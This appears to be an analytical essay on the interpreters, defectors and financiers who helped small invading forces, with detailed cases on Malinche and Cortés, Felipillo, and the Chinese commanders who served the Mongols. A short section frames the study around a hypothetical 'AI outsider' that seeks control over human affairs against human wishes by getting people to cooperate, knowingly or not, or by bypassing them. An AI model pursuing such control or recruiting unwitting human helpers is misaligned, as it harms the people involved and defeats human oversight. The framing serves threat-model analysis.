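# Interpreters, defectors and financiers: the local intermediaries of conquest, and whether an AI would need them

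## What a small invading force lacks, and who supplies it

Small forces from outside have often taken control of societies many times their size with the help of people who lived there. Some of these people translated, while others guided the invaders' armies, commanded their troops, collected their taxes or lent them money for the next campaign. Historians call them intermediaries, brokers, go-betweens or collaborators, though later nationalists have more often called them traitors. Much of the scholarship on them concerns the European overseas empires, but conquerors relied on local help before those empires existed, and non-European conquerors did so too.

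A few hundred or a few thousand newcomers who know neither the language nor the land cannot talk to the millions who live there, feed themselves for long, tell which lord resents his neighbour, or staff a treasury. In *Cooperation and Empire*, a collection of studies covering the sixteenth to the twentieth century, Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues show that European armies had to find fighters, carriers, labourers, supplies, guides and even medical help on the spot. They conclude that the invaders could not have won their wars or kept what they won without some of the local population. They also quote the historians Jane Burbank and Frederick Cooper, who argue that no ruler of an empire could ever send out enough governors, generals and tax collectors to run the places he had taken.

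Better weapons are the obvious rival explanation for a small force's success. They can decide a battle, but the winner still has to find out whom to tax, and small forces have also won without them. Boahen, in *General History of Africa, Volume 7*, gives weapons great weight in explaining the European conquest of Africa after 1880. The invaders' breech-loading rifles fired about ten times as fast as the muskets that African rulers had stockpiled, and the Maxim gun was faster still. But at Plassey in 1757, according to the National Army Museum's *Battle of Plassey*, the British had only ten guns and two small howitzers, and they beat a Bengal army that had fifty field guns under French officers.

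Invaders still needed local knowledge after the fighting ended. German officials in Cameroon, which Germany held from 1884, wanted to rule through chiefs but had trouble finding out who the chiefs were. They gave the title of *Häuptling* (chief) to men whose earlier positions had differed widely, and when a community objected, they sometimes had to concede that its supposed chief had no standing there. Bührer and colleagues take this case from a chapter by Ulrike Schaper. According to another chapter, by Ralph Austen, the British in India could take over the Mughal emperors' revenue system along with the men who ran it, but most of Africa south of the Sahara had hardly any state bureaucracy, so colonial governments there had to build rural tax collection from nothing. Local people can supply only what their society has, so an invader who needs credit will find bankers in Bengal but may find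 none elsewhere.

### Intermediaries, allies, soldiers and subjects

An *outsider* is a party that seeks control over a society it does not belong to and at first understands poorly. An *intermediary* is a member of that society, or someone at home in it, who supplies the outsider with something it cannot easily supply itself. An intermediary need not have been born in the society. According to *Malinche* (Fitch, 2004), the first official interpreter of Hernán Cortés, the Spanish conqueror of Mexico, was a fellow Spaniard who had lived among the Maya and learned a Mayan language.

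Intermediaries could also be important without holding high rank. The American Historical Association's *Revisiting the Bargain of Collaboration in Colonial and Postcolonial Africa, Part 1* (2022), the programme of a conference panel, counts translators, clerks, letter writers and "bush lawyers" among the go-betweens of colonial Africa. These jobs were officially lowly, but Osborn and Roberts, in *Intermediaries, Interpreters, and Clerks*, call them "linchpins of colonial rule" because the people who held them stood between European officials, chiefs and everyone else, and could alter what passed between them. The young Nelson Mandela hoped to become an interpreter or a clerk.

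Three kinds of intermediary recur in the history of conquest:

- An *interpreter* carries meaning between languages and often also advises and negotiates, as Malinche did for Cortés.
- A *defector* leaves the service of one side and puts skill, knowledge, followers or office at the disposal of the other. Liu Zheng, a Chinese general who went over to the Mongols, is an example.
- A *financier* lends, transfers or changes money for the outsider, or withholds it from the outsider's enemy. The Jagat Seths, a family of bankers in Bengal, plotted with the British against their own ruler.

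One person can fill more than one of these roles. For example, a defector who knows the enemy's language will probably also interpret.

An *ally*, by contrast, is a state or community that fights beside the outsider under its own leaders, as the Mexican state of Tlaxcala did beside Cortés. An ally has its own army and war aims, and can make a separate peace. Losing an ally weakens the outsider much more than losing a single interpreter or general, unless nobody else can do that person's work. Allies and individual intermediaries are easy to confuse in the sources because an ally's leaders also pass on information and advice, and because alliances change over time. The Nizam of Hyderabad, who ruled a large state in southern India, at first treated British envoys as clients, or at best as auxiliaries, and asked them for troops to use against his Indian rivals. Once he could not do without the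 troops they supplied, the British used those troops to control him, and the alliance turned into indirect rule.

Hired soldiers are a harder case, since invaders plainly needed them. Of the roughly 3,000 men the British brought to Plassey, 2,100 were sepoys, Indian infantry in British pay. The British could not have fought without sepoys as a group. But an intermediary matters as an individual or as one of a few, whereas a sepoy served under British officers and could have been replaced by any of thousands of other men.

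The subject who merely submits is at the far end of the range. He pays the tax and keeps quiet, which gives the outsider a peaceful district but no skill, contact or loan that it lacked. A village headman who submits in spring and collects the new ruler's tax in autumn has gone from subject to intermediary, as many people did.

### Robinson's theory of collaboration

The British historian Ronald Robinson made local helpers central to the theory of empire. In 1953 he and John Gallagher published "The Imperialism of Free Trade", an article on what they called informal empire, by which they meant British influence, sometimes amounting to control, in countries where Britain had no sovereignty. This raised the question of how a state can control a country it does not govern. Attard (2022), in *Informal Empire*, describes collaboration as the complement to that idea, and as what made both formal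 and informal empire work. Robinson set out his theory of it in "Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism: Sketch for a Theory of Collaboration", first given as a seminar paper at Oxford in 1969 and published in 1972.

Robinson's puzzle, which Bührer and colleagues quote, was how "a handful of European pro-consuls" could steer the many different societies of Africa and Asia, and why those same officials later gave way to nationalist movements also led by rather few people. He looked to the colonized societies for the causes of empire, where earlier theories had looked to Europe. Robinson argued that local collaboration helped to create the empires, then to preserve them, and finally to dissolve them, since an empire that depends on collaborators is in trouble when they stop cooperating.

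His evidence came from European expansion in Africa and Asia and from settler colonies, and he wrote mostly about elites who could strike deals with a governor or consul. He regarded white settlers and planters as "pre-fabricated collaborators" who did not need winning over. Other historians have since applied his phrase "bargain of collaboration" to people much further down the social scale. One subject of the American Historical Association panel, Mademba Sèye, joined the French post and telegraph service in West Africa in 1869 and served the French so faithfully that they made him king of a region they had just conquered.

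Bührer and colleagues doubt Robinson's assumption about settlers, who were often poor collaborators. During the Napoleonic Wars, the planters of French Martinique sympathized with Britain, the enemy, and rewarded their governor for ignoring orders from Paris. In German Southwest Africa, settlers robbed and killed local people while the authorities were trying to keep the peace, which helped cause the Herero and Nama risings. The same scholars also allow that Robinson's thesis may, to some extent, have been a truism, though one that most earlier historians had ignored. That criticism has some force, because every government needs somebody's cooperation. The theory is informative only when a historian can say who supplied what, and how the conqueror would have managed without it.

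The main objection to the word "collaboration" is that it implies a choice, and many intermediaries were in no position to refuse. The people of Tabasco, on the Gulf coast of Mexico, gave Malinche to Cortés as a slave. When cooperation failed, colonial governments usually tried to enforce it by violence. This coercion is hard to see in the documents because officials collected declarations of consent from local leaders, frequently under threat, to impress their own ministers and rival powers. Bührer and colleagues consider even "forced cooperation" too mild a term for slavery.

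They find that colonial states were weak on the ground, which left their local helpers room to bargain in all but extreme situations. For most purposes they replace "collaboration" with "cooperation", though they admit that the new word has the opposite fault, because it sounds friendly and can make exploitation look benign.

The objection damages Robinson's vocabulary more than his causal claim. A guide forced at swordpoint to lead an army through a mountain pass is still part of the explanation for its victory. How to judge him is a separate question, and the answer depends mostly on the fact that he was coerced. Coercion also has some bearing on the causal question, because people who serve under threat have reasons to mislead, delay and run away. An outsider who relies on force alone may therefore get worse help than one who pays.

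### Why "traitor" misleads

In modern Māori, *kupapa* means a traitor to one's own people. Vincent O'Malley, another contributor to *Cooperation and Empire*, found that during the New Zealand Wars of the nineteenth century it referred to people who preferred to stay neutral. There was then no united Māori nation for them to betray. Those who did work with the British Crown chose when and for what purpose, and some changed sides when resistance suited them better. The accusation of treachery came later, from people who thought of themselves as one nation and assumed that Māori during the wars had too.

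The same problem arises wherever an invader found several peoples whom later generations saw as one. A Tlaxcalan who fought the Aztecs in 1521 was fighting a foreign enemy, because the two peoples did not yet share a Mexican identity.

Boahen goes further and rejects the word "collaborator" as well, at least for African rulers in the decades after 1880, calling it inaccurate, derogatory and Eurocentric. In his account, these rulers cared about their sovereignty, and a king such as Tofa of Porto Novo, in what is now Benin, allied himself with the Europeans to protect it. Other rulers hoped to win back independence they had lost to an African neighbour. This argument is persuasive for kings but does not easily extend to a clerk or a slave, who had no sovereignty to defend. Boahen's claim that nobody was prepared to compromise on sovereignty also seems too sweeping for a whole continent.

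It can make sense to speak of betrayal even where there is no nation to betray, because an officer can break faith with the man he serves. Mir Jafar commanded the cavalry of the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, but the other side had secretly offered him the throne, and he kept his men out of the fight. Bührer and colleagues reserve the word "collaboration" for people who served an empire voluntarily, knowing that it would destroy the existing order rather than take it over as earlier conquerors had. Their example is Ghulam Husain Khan, whose forefathers had served the Mughal and Bengal governments. He offered his services to the British in the 1770s, and he also wrote a history describing how British misrule was draining Bengal of its wealth. This test is hard to meet, because few intermediaries left such a record of what they foresaw.

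### Three conquests

Cortés landed on Mexico's Gulf coast in 1519 with roughly 500 Spaniards. His chief opponents were the Mexica, usually called the Aztecs, whose capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on the site of present-day Mexico City. Tlaxcala, a state east of the capital, first fought him and then joined him. Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521.

**China, 1211–1279.** When Chinggis Khan invaded in 1211, the Jin dynasty, whose Jurchen rulers came from Manchuria, held northern China, and the Song dynasty held the south. The Jin fell in 1234. Chinggis's grandson Khubilai took the Song capital, Hangzhou, in 1276 and destroyed the last Song fleet off the southern coast in 1279. The Mongol armies were far larger than Cortés's band and were small only relative to a population in the tens of millions.

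**Bengal and western India, from 1757.** The East India Company was a British trading corporation with its own army. On 23 June 1757, about 3,000 men under Robert Clive defeated about 50,000 at Plassey, about a hundred miles north of Calcutta. The larger army was led by Siraj-ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, who had French support. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's revenue. In western India the Company was based in Bombay and mainly fought the Marathas, a confederacy of Hindu-led states, which it finally defeated in 1818.

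### The AI outsider

An *AI outsider* is a hypothetical AI system, or group of systems, that seeks control over human affairs against human wishes. Intermediaries matter to it because people hold most of the means of control. They occupy the offices, own the bank accounts, sign the contracts, carry the keys and do the physical work. An AI outsider would have to get people to cooperate, knowingly or not, or *bypass* them, which means finding another way to get what an intermediary would have supplied. It might need human help, find it merely convenient, or manage without it, and the answer may differ for language, money and manual labour.

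## Interpreters: Malinche and the conquest of Mexico

When Cortés left Cuba for the mainland in 1519, he needed an interpreter. He took Melchor, a Maya whom an earlier Spanish expedition had captured, but Melchor spoke little Spanish and soon ran away. On the island of Cozumel, Cortés found a better interpreter in Jerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard who had survived a shipwreck eight years before and had learned the language of the Yucatán Maya as their slave. The chronicler Torquemada, in *De cómo pasó adelante Fernando Cortés y lo que le sucedió*, writes that Cortés was very pleased, because he expected Aguilar's Maya to make it easy to deal with the people of the country. But Aguilar could help only where people spoke Maya, and he did not know Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs.

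### How Malinche came to the Spaniards

The woman who closed this gap came to Cortés as part of a peace settlement. After he defeated the Chontal Maya of Tabasco in the spring of 1519, they gave him twenty young women, including her. Samuels's *La Malinche* pieces together her earlier life, largely from Camilla Townsend's history of the Aztecs, *Fifth Sun* (2019). She was born at Coatzacoalcos, on the Gulf coast, where she learned Nahuatl. Her captors took her as a girl to the port of Xicallanco and traded her for beans or bolts of cloth. She ended up among the Chontal and learned their language too.

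Cortés at first gave Malinche to one of his senior men, Alonso Hernández de Puertocarrero. The Spaniards didn't find out that she spoke Nahuatl until they moved west and Aguilar could no longer understand people. Nobody knows whether she offered to interpret or they asked her to. Cortés reportedly promised her "more than her liberty" if she helped him find and speak to Moctezuma, the Aztec ruler.

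The Spaniards baptized her Marina. Nahuatl has no *r*, so its speakers said "Malina" and added the respectful ending *-tzin*. The Spaniards then turned Malintzin into Malinche. Fitch writes that local people often called Cortés "El Malinche", after the woman who spoke for him.

Most of what historians know of Malinche's childhood comes from Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a soldier in the expedition who wrote about thirty years later. In his version she was the daughter of lords, and her mother gave her away after remarrying, to protect a new son's inheritance. Valdeón (2013), in *Doña Marina/La Malinche*, reports the linguist Frances Karttunen's argument that Malinche's noble birth is supported by her ability to follow "lordly speech", the formal Nahuatl of rulers, which had to be learned through schooling. Fitch suspects that both the Spaniards and the Mexica may have invented a noble family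 for her, because neither could accept a lowborn woman in such a position. Karttunen's argument is stronger, though it assumes that Malinche handled lordly speech well, which nobody can now check. The date of her death is also uncertain. Samuels puts it at about 1529 and Fitch at 1551 or 1552.

### The translation chain

Cortés spoke to Aguilar in Spanish, Aguilar repeated the message to Malinche in Maya, and she translated it into Nahuatl for the person Cortés was addressing. Replies came back through the same chain in reverse. Neither Aguilar nor Malinche knew the language of the Totonacs, a people of the Gulf coast, so the Totonacs' own interpreters translated their words into Nahuatl for her. Karttunen marvels that anything survived translation through four languages.

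A message can lose more meaning as the chain of translations gets longer. If each translation kept a hypothetical 90% of the meaning, two would keep 81% (0.9 × 0.9), and the four needed for a question and its answer would keep about 66%.

| Interpreters in the chain | One message | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Malinche alone | 90% | 81% |
| Aguilar and Malinche | 81% | 66% |
| Aguilar, Malinche and a Totonac interpreter | 73% | 53% |

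The calculation assumes that meaning is lost evenly, but some mistakes matter far more than others. Dropping the word "not" from a threat could start a war, while an interpreter can drop half of a compliment without harm. The calculation also leaves out the ways people clear up misunderstandings, such as asking again, pointing or drawing. When Malinche passed on a demand for gold discs after the fall of Tenochtitlan, she made a circle with her hands to show their size. A good interpreter may also add meaning by explaining something the speaker took for granted.

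Some failures don't depend on the number of links. The historian Salvador de Madariaga, whom Valdeón quotes, wondered what the Tlaxcalans could have made of Spanish preaching about the Virgin Mary. Even if Aguilar and Malinche translated it well, the listeners had to fit her among their own gods. The model also holds only if the interpreters are honest.

It is hard to say when Malinche's Spanish became good enough to make Aguilar unnecessary. Samuels, following Townsend, says she learned enough within weeks and months. But she was still working through him at Cholula in October 1519, about half a year after she joined the expedition. In *Letter, Hernán Cortés*, an extract from his second letter to the king, Cortés writes that she told Aguilar what she had heard there and Aguilar told him. Bernal Díaz also describes Cortés giving orders to both interpreters in that city, in the American Historical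 Association's excerpt *Cholulans and Mexicas Plot to Defeat Spaniards*.

A month later Cortés met Moctezuma, and in the best-known Nahuatl account of the meeting Malinche interprets alone. But that account was written decades later and could easily have left out Aguilar. She may have understood a good deal of Spanish for some time before Cortés felt able to do without him. She and Aguilar evidently worked closely, since some of the soldiers thought she was his wife.

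### Translating, advising and negotiating

Many historians describe Malinche as an adviser and diplomat as well as a translator. The evidence for these roles varies a good deal in quality. Cortés wrote to the king during the war and wanted the credit for himself. Bernal Díaz admired her and wrote from memory. The Franciscan friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled the *Florentine Codex*, a sixteenth-century encyclopedia of central Mexican life, with Indigenous scribes and advisers. Its parallel Nahuatl and Spanish texts sometimes disagree.

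All three confirm that she translated, though Cortés mentions her only twice in his letters and often writes as if he and the local lords shared a language. In his *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V* (2002), dated October 1520, he recalls asking one lord whether he was a subject of Moctezuma. The man replied in astonishment, "Who is not a subject of Muteczuma?" Cortés quotes the reply directly without mentioning who translated it. The Mexica paid more attention to the interpreter. According to Sahagún's *Moctezuma Learns of Malinche* (2004), a translated chapter of the Codex, messengers told Moctezuma before the Spaniards arrived that "a woman of our people" was interpreting for them.

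The evidence that she explained local politics is much weaker. In his second letter Cortés credits the people of Cempoala, on the Gulf coast, with the advice that mattered most on his march inland. They told him that the Tlaxcalans were Moctezuma's enemies and might ally with the Spaniards. When some of Moctezuma's subjects urged him to go around Tlaxcala, the Cempoalans warned him that this was a trick, and he believed them. Malinche presumably translated the advice, but it came from the Cempoalans. She had also spent years in slavery among the Maya, so she may have known little about the politics of the central highlands.

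Later witnesses gave her a larger role. Some told Spanish officials that her knowledge of local customs had helped Cortés get food, and her grandson claimed that the conquest had succeeded because of her. Valdeón points out that many of these statements date from well after her death. The grandson could only have been repeating what his elders told him, and he had a family interest in her fame. Samuels says that she advised caution and peaceful contact with local communities. That is plausible, but her advice would be hard to separate from what Cortés wanted anyway.

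There is better evidence that she negotiated, most of it from the Codex. In one scene the Spaniards have just plundered Moctezuma's storehouse and want food. In the Nahuatl of Lockhart's *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 18*, Malinche climbs onto a flat roof, summons the nobles, tells them that the Spaniards are exhausted and asks why they will not come. The nobles stay away but send the food. In the Spanish column Cortés gives the order through her, but he does not appear in the Nahuatl. Sahagún's *Dona Marina, Cortes’ Translator*, an online edition of this chapter, remarks that the orders in the Nahuatl seem to be hers alone.

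In a later scene, Malinche makes it clearer that she is speaking for Cortés. In Lockhart's *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 41*, after the surrender of Tenochtitlan, Cortés wants the gold that his men lost on an earlier retreat from the city. The Mexica leaders offer excuses, and Malinche keeps pressing them, beginning her demands with "The Captain says". The two scenes make it likely that Nahuas treated her as a person with authority and that she chose her own words and tone, but they do not establish that she chose the demands. Valdeón raises the same difficulty about another Aztec account, in which Cortés and Malinche both grow angry at the sight of some gold. She may have been angry herself or acting out his anger for the listeners.

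### The alleged plot at Cholula

Malinche's reputation as a traitor rests mainly on Cholula, a city on the road to Tenochtitlan where the Spaniards and their allies killed thousands of people. Cortés told the king that he had attacked to prevent an ambush. On the way in he had seen barricaded streets and stones piled on the roofs, and the Cholulans fed his men worse each day. Then a local woman told his interpreter that Moctezuma's men were waiting nearby, and offered to shelter her. Cortés questioned a passing Cholulan, who confirmed the plot. He invited the city's leaders to a meeting, tied them up and gave the signal to attack. By his own count his men killed more than 3,000 people in two hours, and more than 5,000 Tlaxcalans and Cempoalans helped him drive out the rest.

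Bernal Díaz tells a livelier story and gives Malinche the leading part. In the chapter translated as *An Old Woman Warns Dona Marina of the Plot to Kill* (Díaz del Castillo, 2004), a chief's wife offers Malinche safety and marriage to her son. Malinche pretends to accept. She says she must first collect her clothes and jewels, keeps the woman talking until she has learned how the plot began, and goes straight to Cortés rather than through Aguilar. Two priests have already revealed the plot, so the woman mainly confirms what Cortés knows. In a passage that the American Historical Association prints as *Spaniards Attack Cholulans*, the city's leaders then admit the plot and blame Moctezuma's orders.

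Lockhart's *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 11* mentions neither a plot nor Malinche. In this account, the Tlaxcalans hate the Cholulans and persuade the Spaniards to kill them, and the victims gather unarmed in a temple courtyard. Its Nahua writers had loyalties too, since they told the story from the side of the Mexica, who were Cholula's friends.

Some historians accept that there was a plot. Others think that the Tlaxcalans, who wanted to loot the city, fed Cortés false rumours, or that frightened soldiers misread what they saw. Ross Hassig, whom Valdeón quotes, thinks an unprovoked massacre is much more likely and that Malinche's discovery was probably invented later to justify Cortés under Spanish law. The story did gain details over time, but Hassig goes too far in calling all of it a late invention, because Cortés told the king about the woman's warning a year after the killings.

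The translation chain weakens the case for the plot. Cortés's witnesses (the old woman, the man he questioned, the priests and the leaders who confessed) seem to agree, but he understood none of them directly. Everything the Cholulans told him came through Malinche, usually with Aguilar after her, and so did the Tlaxcalans' warnings. If she misunderstood the first report, or believed a rumour, that could have shaped how she understood the later answers. The only evidence that did not depend on an interpreter was the barricades and the stones, which frightened townspeople might have put there to defend themselves.

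We therefore cannot say whether Malinche saved the Spaniards, helped to cause a massacre by mistake, or had little to do with it. The charge of betrayal fails in any case, because she had no ethnic loyalty to break. Karttunen observes that she was not a Cholulan and had no reason to trust the city's people.

### Moctezuma's speech

Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in November 1519, and Moctezuma welcomed him with a speech. In the version Cortés sent to the king, reprinted in PBS's *The Fall of the Aztecs*, Moctezuma gives up his empire. He says his people have always expected the descendants of an ancient lord to return and rule them, and he promises that "we will obey you and hold you as our lord". If he meant this, one of the most powerful rulers in the Americas surrendered to a few hundred strangers because of a legend.

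The Nahuatl version is almost as deferential and, taken literally, also sounds like a surrender. In Lockhart's *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 16*, Moctezuma welcomes Cortés to "your seat of authority" and says he has only looked after it for him. He calls himself a poor vassal and invites Cortés to enjoy the palace.

But high-ranking Nahuas used such language as a courtesy. When an important guest arrived, the host was expected to belittle himself and offer everything he had. The offer was no more literal than a Spaniard's "my house is your house". In another Spanish account of the meeting, printed by American Heritage, Moctezuma leads Cortés to a room and tells him, "You are now in your own house", before urging him to eat and rest. Díaz del Castillo describes a later speech, made after dinner, that also begins as a host's welcome, with Moctezuma rejoicing to have such valiant gentlemen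 under his roof.

Matthew Restall takes this argument furthest in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). Polite Nahuatl often required a speaker to say the opposite of what he meant, so a translation that lost the politeness could reverse the message. On this reading, Moctezuma was showing how great he was by being gracious to a visitor, and may even have thought the Spaniards were submitting to him. The 90% example doesn't cover this kind of error, because an interpreter can translate every word correctly and still get the message wrong.

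Malinche was perhaps the person least likely to make the mistake. If Karttunen is right about her command of lordly speech, she knew the convention. But it would not have been easy to explain to Cortés, either in Maya through Aguilar or in Spanish, which she had been learning for only a few months.

Cortés also had a reason to prefer the literal meaning, whatever she told him. He had already assured the king that he would take Moctezuma dead or alive, or make him a subject of the Spanish crown. A voluntary submission would fulfil that promise and let him treat later resistance as rebellion. Some of the fault was probably his, since he was writing about a year after the event to a king who could not check his account.

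The Codex does not establish what Moctezuma said, because Sahagún and his Nahua colleagues produced it decades after the conquest, when Spanish ideas about the event had had time to spread. Small differences between its Nahuatl and Spanish columns show how the story could change. Moctezuma bows deeply in the Nahuatl but prostrates himself in Sahagún's Spanish. In the Nahuatl, earlier rulers have foretold that the visitor would come to acquaint himself with his city and take his seat, which becomes coming to rule these realms in the Spanish. The courtesy explanation fits the surviving words better than a sudden surrender does, and it would also explain why a ruler with a large army still behaved like a host.

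### How free was she?

Karttunen gives the bleakest account of Malinche's position. When the Tabascans handed her over, she had nowhere to flee and, in Karttunen's view, nobody to betray. Karttunen sees a gifted woman "carving out survival one day at a time", rather than a love story or a tale of ambition. Only her gift for languages could improve her treatment.

Townsend agrees that Malinche had almost no choices at first, and that nobody in her world would have expected her to be loyal to Moctezuma. But Townsend describes her as bargaining hard to protect herself, her children and her people once she had something to bargain with. By 1524 Malinche ran her own household, trained other translators and had obtained her home village, Olutla, as an *encomienda*, a grant of the inhabitants' labour and tribute. Townsend doubts that Cortés would have thought of the grant unprompted.

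Restall counts the search for an interpreter among the routine steps of Spanish conquest, which makes Cortés less of a genius for finding one and Malinche less exceptional. In *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), he also stresses how many Indigenous women the Spaniards enslaved and abused during the war, and he dismisses the idea of a romance between Malinche and Cortés.

Valdeón is the most cautious of the four. He criticizes translation scholars for using Malinche as a metaphor for treachery or rape without checking what historians know, and he sees no way to establish whose side she was on. He is equally critical of writers who make her a pure victim. The biographer Otilia Meza imagined that people who knew the local languages stood beside her and would have had her tortured for changing a word. Valdeón finds this absurd because the Spaniards badly needed interpreters and had very few.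 His objection is persuasive about her safety, but a master can punish a valuable slave without killing or crippling her.

These views conflict less than they seem, because they describe different kinds of freedom at different dates. In 1519 Malinche could not refuse to serve, and leaving would have meant trusting strangers who might enslave her again. But no Spaniard in the expedition could yet check her Nahuatl, so she had some power over what each side heard, though almost none over her own life. Her *leverage*, meaning what she could get by threatening to withhold her help, was small at first because carrying out the threat would have been so dangerous. It grew as the Spaniards came to rely on her, and Olutla is the clearest sign that she used it.

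### Melchor and Felipillo

Melchor, whom Spaniards had seized on the coast of Yucatán in 1517, left Cortés in Tabasco. Bernal Díaz recalls that Melchor hung his Spanish clothes in a palm grove, took a canoe and went over to the local people by night. Cortés was annoyed, mostly because he feared what Melchor would tell them. Prisoners later claimed that Melchor had urged the Tabascans to attack by day and night because the Spaniards were so few. Díaz adds that the Tabascans sacrificed him after they lost.

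The story may be true, but the defeated Tabascans had good reason to blame an absent man for a war they now regretted. Melchor was an intermediary while he served the Spaniards, but if the story is true, he also shows the danger of using a captive. An interpreter has to live close to the outsiders, and Melchor had spent two years learning how many Spaniards there were and how they lived. The knowledge that made him useful to Cortés was at least as useful to Cortés's enemies. His flight did little lasting damage to the expedition because Cortés had already found Aguilar.

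Felipillo is a harder case, because he stayed with the Spaniards and their own side accused him of mistranslating. He was a young man from the northern coast of the Inca empire whom Francisco Pizarro's expedition had taken and taught some Spanish. At Cajamarca, in November 1532, a friar explained Christianity to the Inca ruler Atahualpa through an interpreter, and the Spaniards then attacked and captured Atahualpa. Garcilaso de la Vega, a chronicler born a few years later to an Inca mother and a Spanish father, wrote that Felipillo had explained the Trinity as three gods plus one god, making four. Other chroniclers made a worse accusation, that he twisted testimony at Atahualpa's trial in 1533 because he wanted one of the ruler's wives.

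The first charge may be unfair. Garcilaso himself conceded that the Inca language had no words for much of what the friar was saying, so a better interpreter might also have failed. Felipillo may not even have been the interpreter, since some accounts name another young man, Martinillo. The second charge was convenient for the Spaniards, who later faced criticism for killing Atahualpa after taking a huge ransom from him.

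An interpreter can produce the same strange sentence whether he is lying, knows too little Spanish or has no word for the Trinity. Pizarro's men could hardly tell which was the cause without a second interpreter whom they trusted more. Diego de Almagro, Pizarro's partner, eventually had Felipillo executed in Chile for plotting with the local people against the Spaniards.

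## Defectors: the Chinese commanders who served the Mongols

When Melchor left Cortés, he took a canoe and what he knew about the Spaniards. The officers who went over to the Mongols in thirteenth-century China had much more to offer. Many brought soldiers with them, and some handed over a whole city. A defector can supply an outsider with four things:

- *Troops.* Shi Tianze left the Jin side in north China and commanded an army of Chinese soldiers for the Mongols.
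- *Technical skill.* Liu Zheng, a Song general, knew how to fight on rivers and helped the Mongols build and train a fleet.
- *Knowledge of the enemy's weak points.* Liu also told Khubilai which Song city to attack, and why earlier invasions had failed.
- *The power to persuade former colleagues.* Lü Wenhuan, who surrendered that city, had relatives and old comrades in command along the Yangtze, and many of them followed him.

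A defector's knowledge of where the enemy's troops are goes out of date when they move, and an outsider can sometimes get it without him, by capturing dispatches or, today, by breaking into a computer network. His skills last longer because he can teach them to others. His influence over old colleagues lasts only while they are willing to listen to him.

### The armies of north China

In 1211 the Jin dynasty had ruled northern China for less than a century. Most of its subjects were Chinese, but many were Khitans, whose Liao dynasty the Jin's Jurchen founders had destroyed in 1125. As Jin control broke down, local leaders raised forces to protect their districts, and some came to terms with the Mongols. Zhang Rou, from what is now Hebei province, led such a force against the Mongols until 1218, when he joined them.

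Ögedei, Chinggis Khan's son and successor, gave large commands to three men who had come over from the Jin: Shi Tianze, Liu Heima and a Khitan named Xiao Chala. Together they led 36 units of 1,000 Chinese soldiers. By 1234, when the Jin fell, Zhang Rou and at least two other commanders also led divisions. A Mongol division nominally had 10,000 men, so the Mongols had more than 60,000 Chinese troops in the north on paper, but probably fewer in reality.

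At first the Mongols had to win over commanders to get their soldiers. But by 1241 about one household in seven in north China was a military household, required to provide soldiers. The government could then raise troops without relying on a commander's personal following.

A defector's soldiers may follow him if he defects again. In 1262 Li Tan, one of Khubilai's Chinese generals, went over to the Song and took his base in Shandong with him. Khubilai soon crushed him. But according to *The Making of Iconic Disloyalty* (Chu, 2015), the revolt made Khubilai suspicious of his Chinese subjects, and he relied more on Central Asian advisers afterwards.

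### Liu Zheng's defection

The northern armies were of limited use against the Song, whose navy controlled the Yangtze. The Mongols learned to overcome that navy partly from Liu Zheng, who changed sides twice. He was born in the north under the Jin and left for the Song as the Jin collapsed. According to the short biography in Chinese Text Project's *劉整* (his name), he became one of the best Song officers in the western province of Sichuan, but he was proud and other generals resented him. After the Mongol campaign of 1258–59, his superiors gave him a low rating for his part in the defence, and he cursed them.

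Yu Xing, who was in charge of Sichuan, and Lü Wende, the most powerful general in the Song army, then summoned Liu. The biography says that Liu expected Yu and his fellow commanders to harm him, and that nobody would hear his appeal. In 1261 he surrendered the city of Luzhou, with its troops and territory, to the Mongols.

Fang (2003), in *Military families and the Southern Song court*, puts most of the blame on Lü Wende, who envied Liu's record in the war and accused him of misusing public money. Fang considers the charge baseless, though that is hard to establish now. The two accounts agree that Liu expected punishment if he stayed, which matters most for his motive.

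Liu later advised Khubilai to concentrate on one important city and use it as a base for the rest of the war. The Mongols had usually attacked the Song on several fronts at once, and they could not feed so many armies for long. Song generals knew this, so they stayed behind their walls, blocked the Yangtze with their ships and waited for the invaders to run out of food. Liu chose Xiangyang and its sister city, Fancheng, which faced each other across the Han River. The Han flows into the middle Yangtze, so an army that held both cities could sail into the centre of Song territory.

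Xiangyang's importance was already obvious from its heavy Song fortifications, but Liu's advice was still valuable because he understood how Song generals thought. When the siege began in late 1267, they assumed that the Mongols would leave as usual, and Lü Wende did not realize how serious the situation was until early 1269. Liu also knew the men he had served with, and he told the Mongols that Lü Wende was the only commander the Song could rely on.

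Lü Wenhuan, Lü Wende's younger brother, commanded Xiangyang. Liu may have enjoyed the thought of ruining the family that had driven him out, but the city's position is enough to explain why he chose it.

### The river fleet

Aju, who commanded the Mongol siege of Xiangyang and Fancheng, soon found that he could not starve the two cities while Song boats kept bringing supplies up the Han. He also had too many horsemen for a siege. According to *The Mongol Siege of Xiangyang and Fan-ch’eng and the Song military* (Hanson, 2004), Aju asked Khubilai for Shi Shu, a northern Chinese commander with several thousand men, most of them infantry. Shi Shu's troops began building 500 river junks and training crews for them. The Chinese Text Project biography credits Liu Zheng with building warships and training river troops in 1270, and Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, says that he started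 the Mongol shipbuilding programme.

HistoryNet's article on Khubilai's navy gives much larger numbers, saying that he ordered 5,000 warships and had Chinese defectors train 70,000 Mongols to serve on them. The article cites no source and wrongly places Xiangyang on the Yangtze. But both totals also appear in the *Yuan History*, the official history of the dynasty Khubilai founded, so they are at least old. They don't necessarily contradict Hanson's figure of 500 junks, which is for an earlier stage of the siege.

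Seventy thousand men in 5,000 vessels would be 14 to a boat, so most of the boats must have been small. The Song also used many small craft, and Hanson reports that their general Xia Gui brought 3,000 junks to relieve Xiangyang in August 1269. Even so, 5,000 may be the number Khubilai ordered rather than what his shipyards delivered, and Yuan officials had good reason to round it up. A fleet of several hundred vessels is fairly safe to assume, and one of several thousand is possible. It is much less likely that the 70,000 men were Mongols. In the last naval battle of the war, in 1279, all but a few thousand of the men on the Mongol side were Han Chinese.

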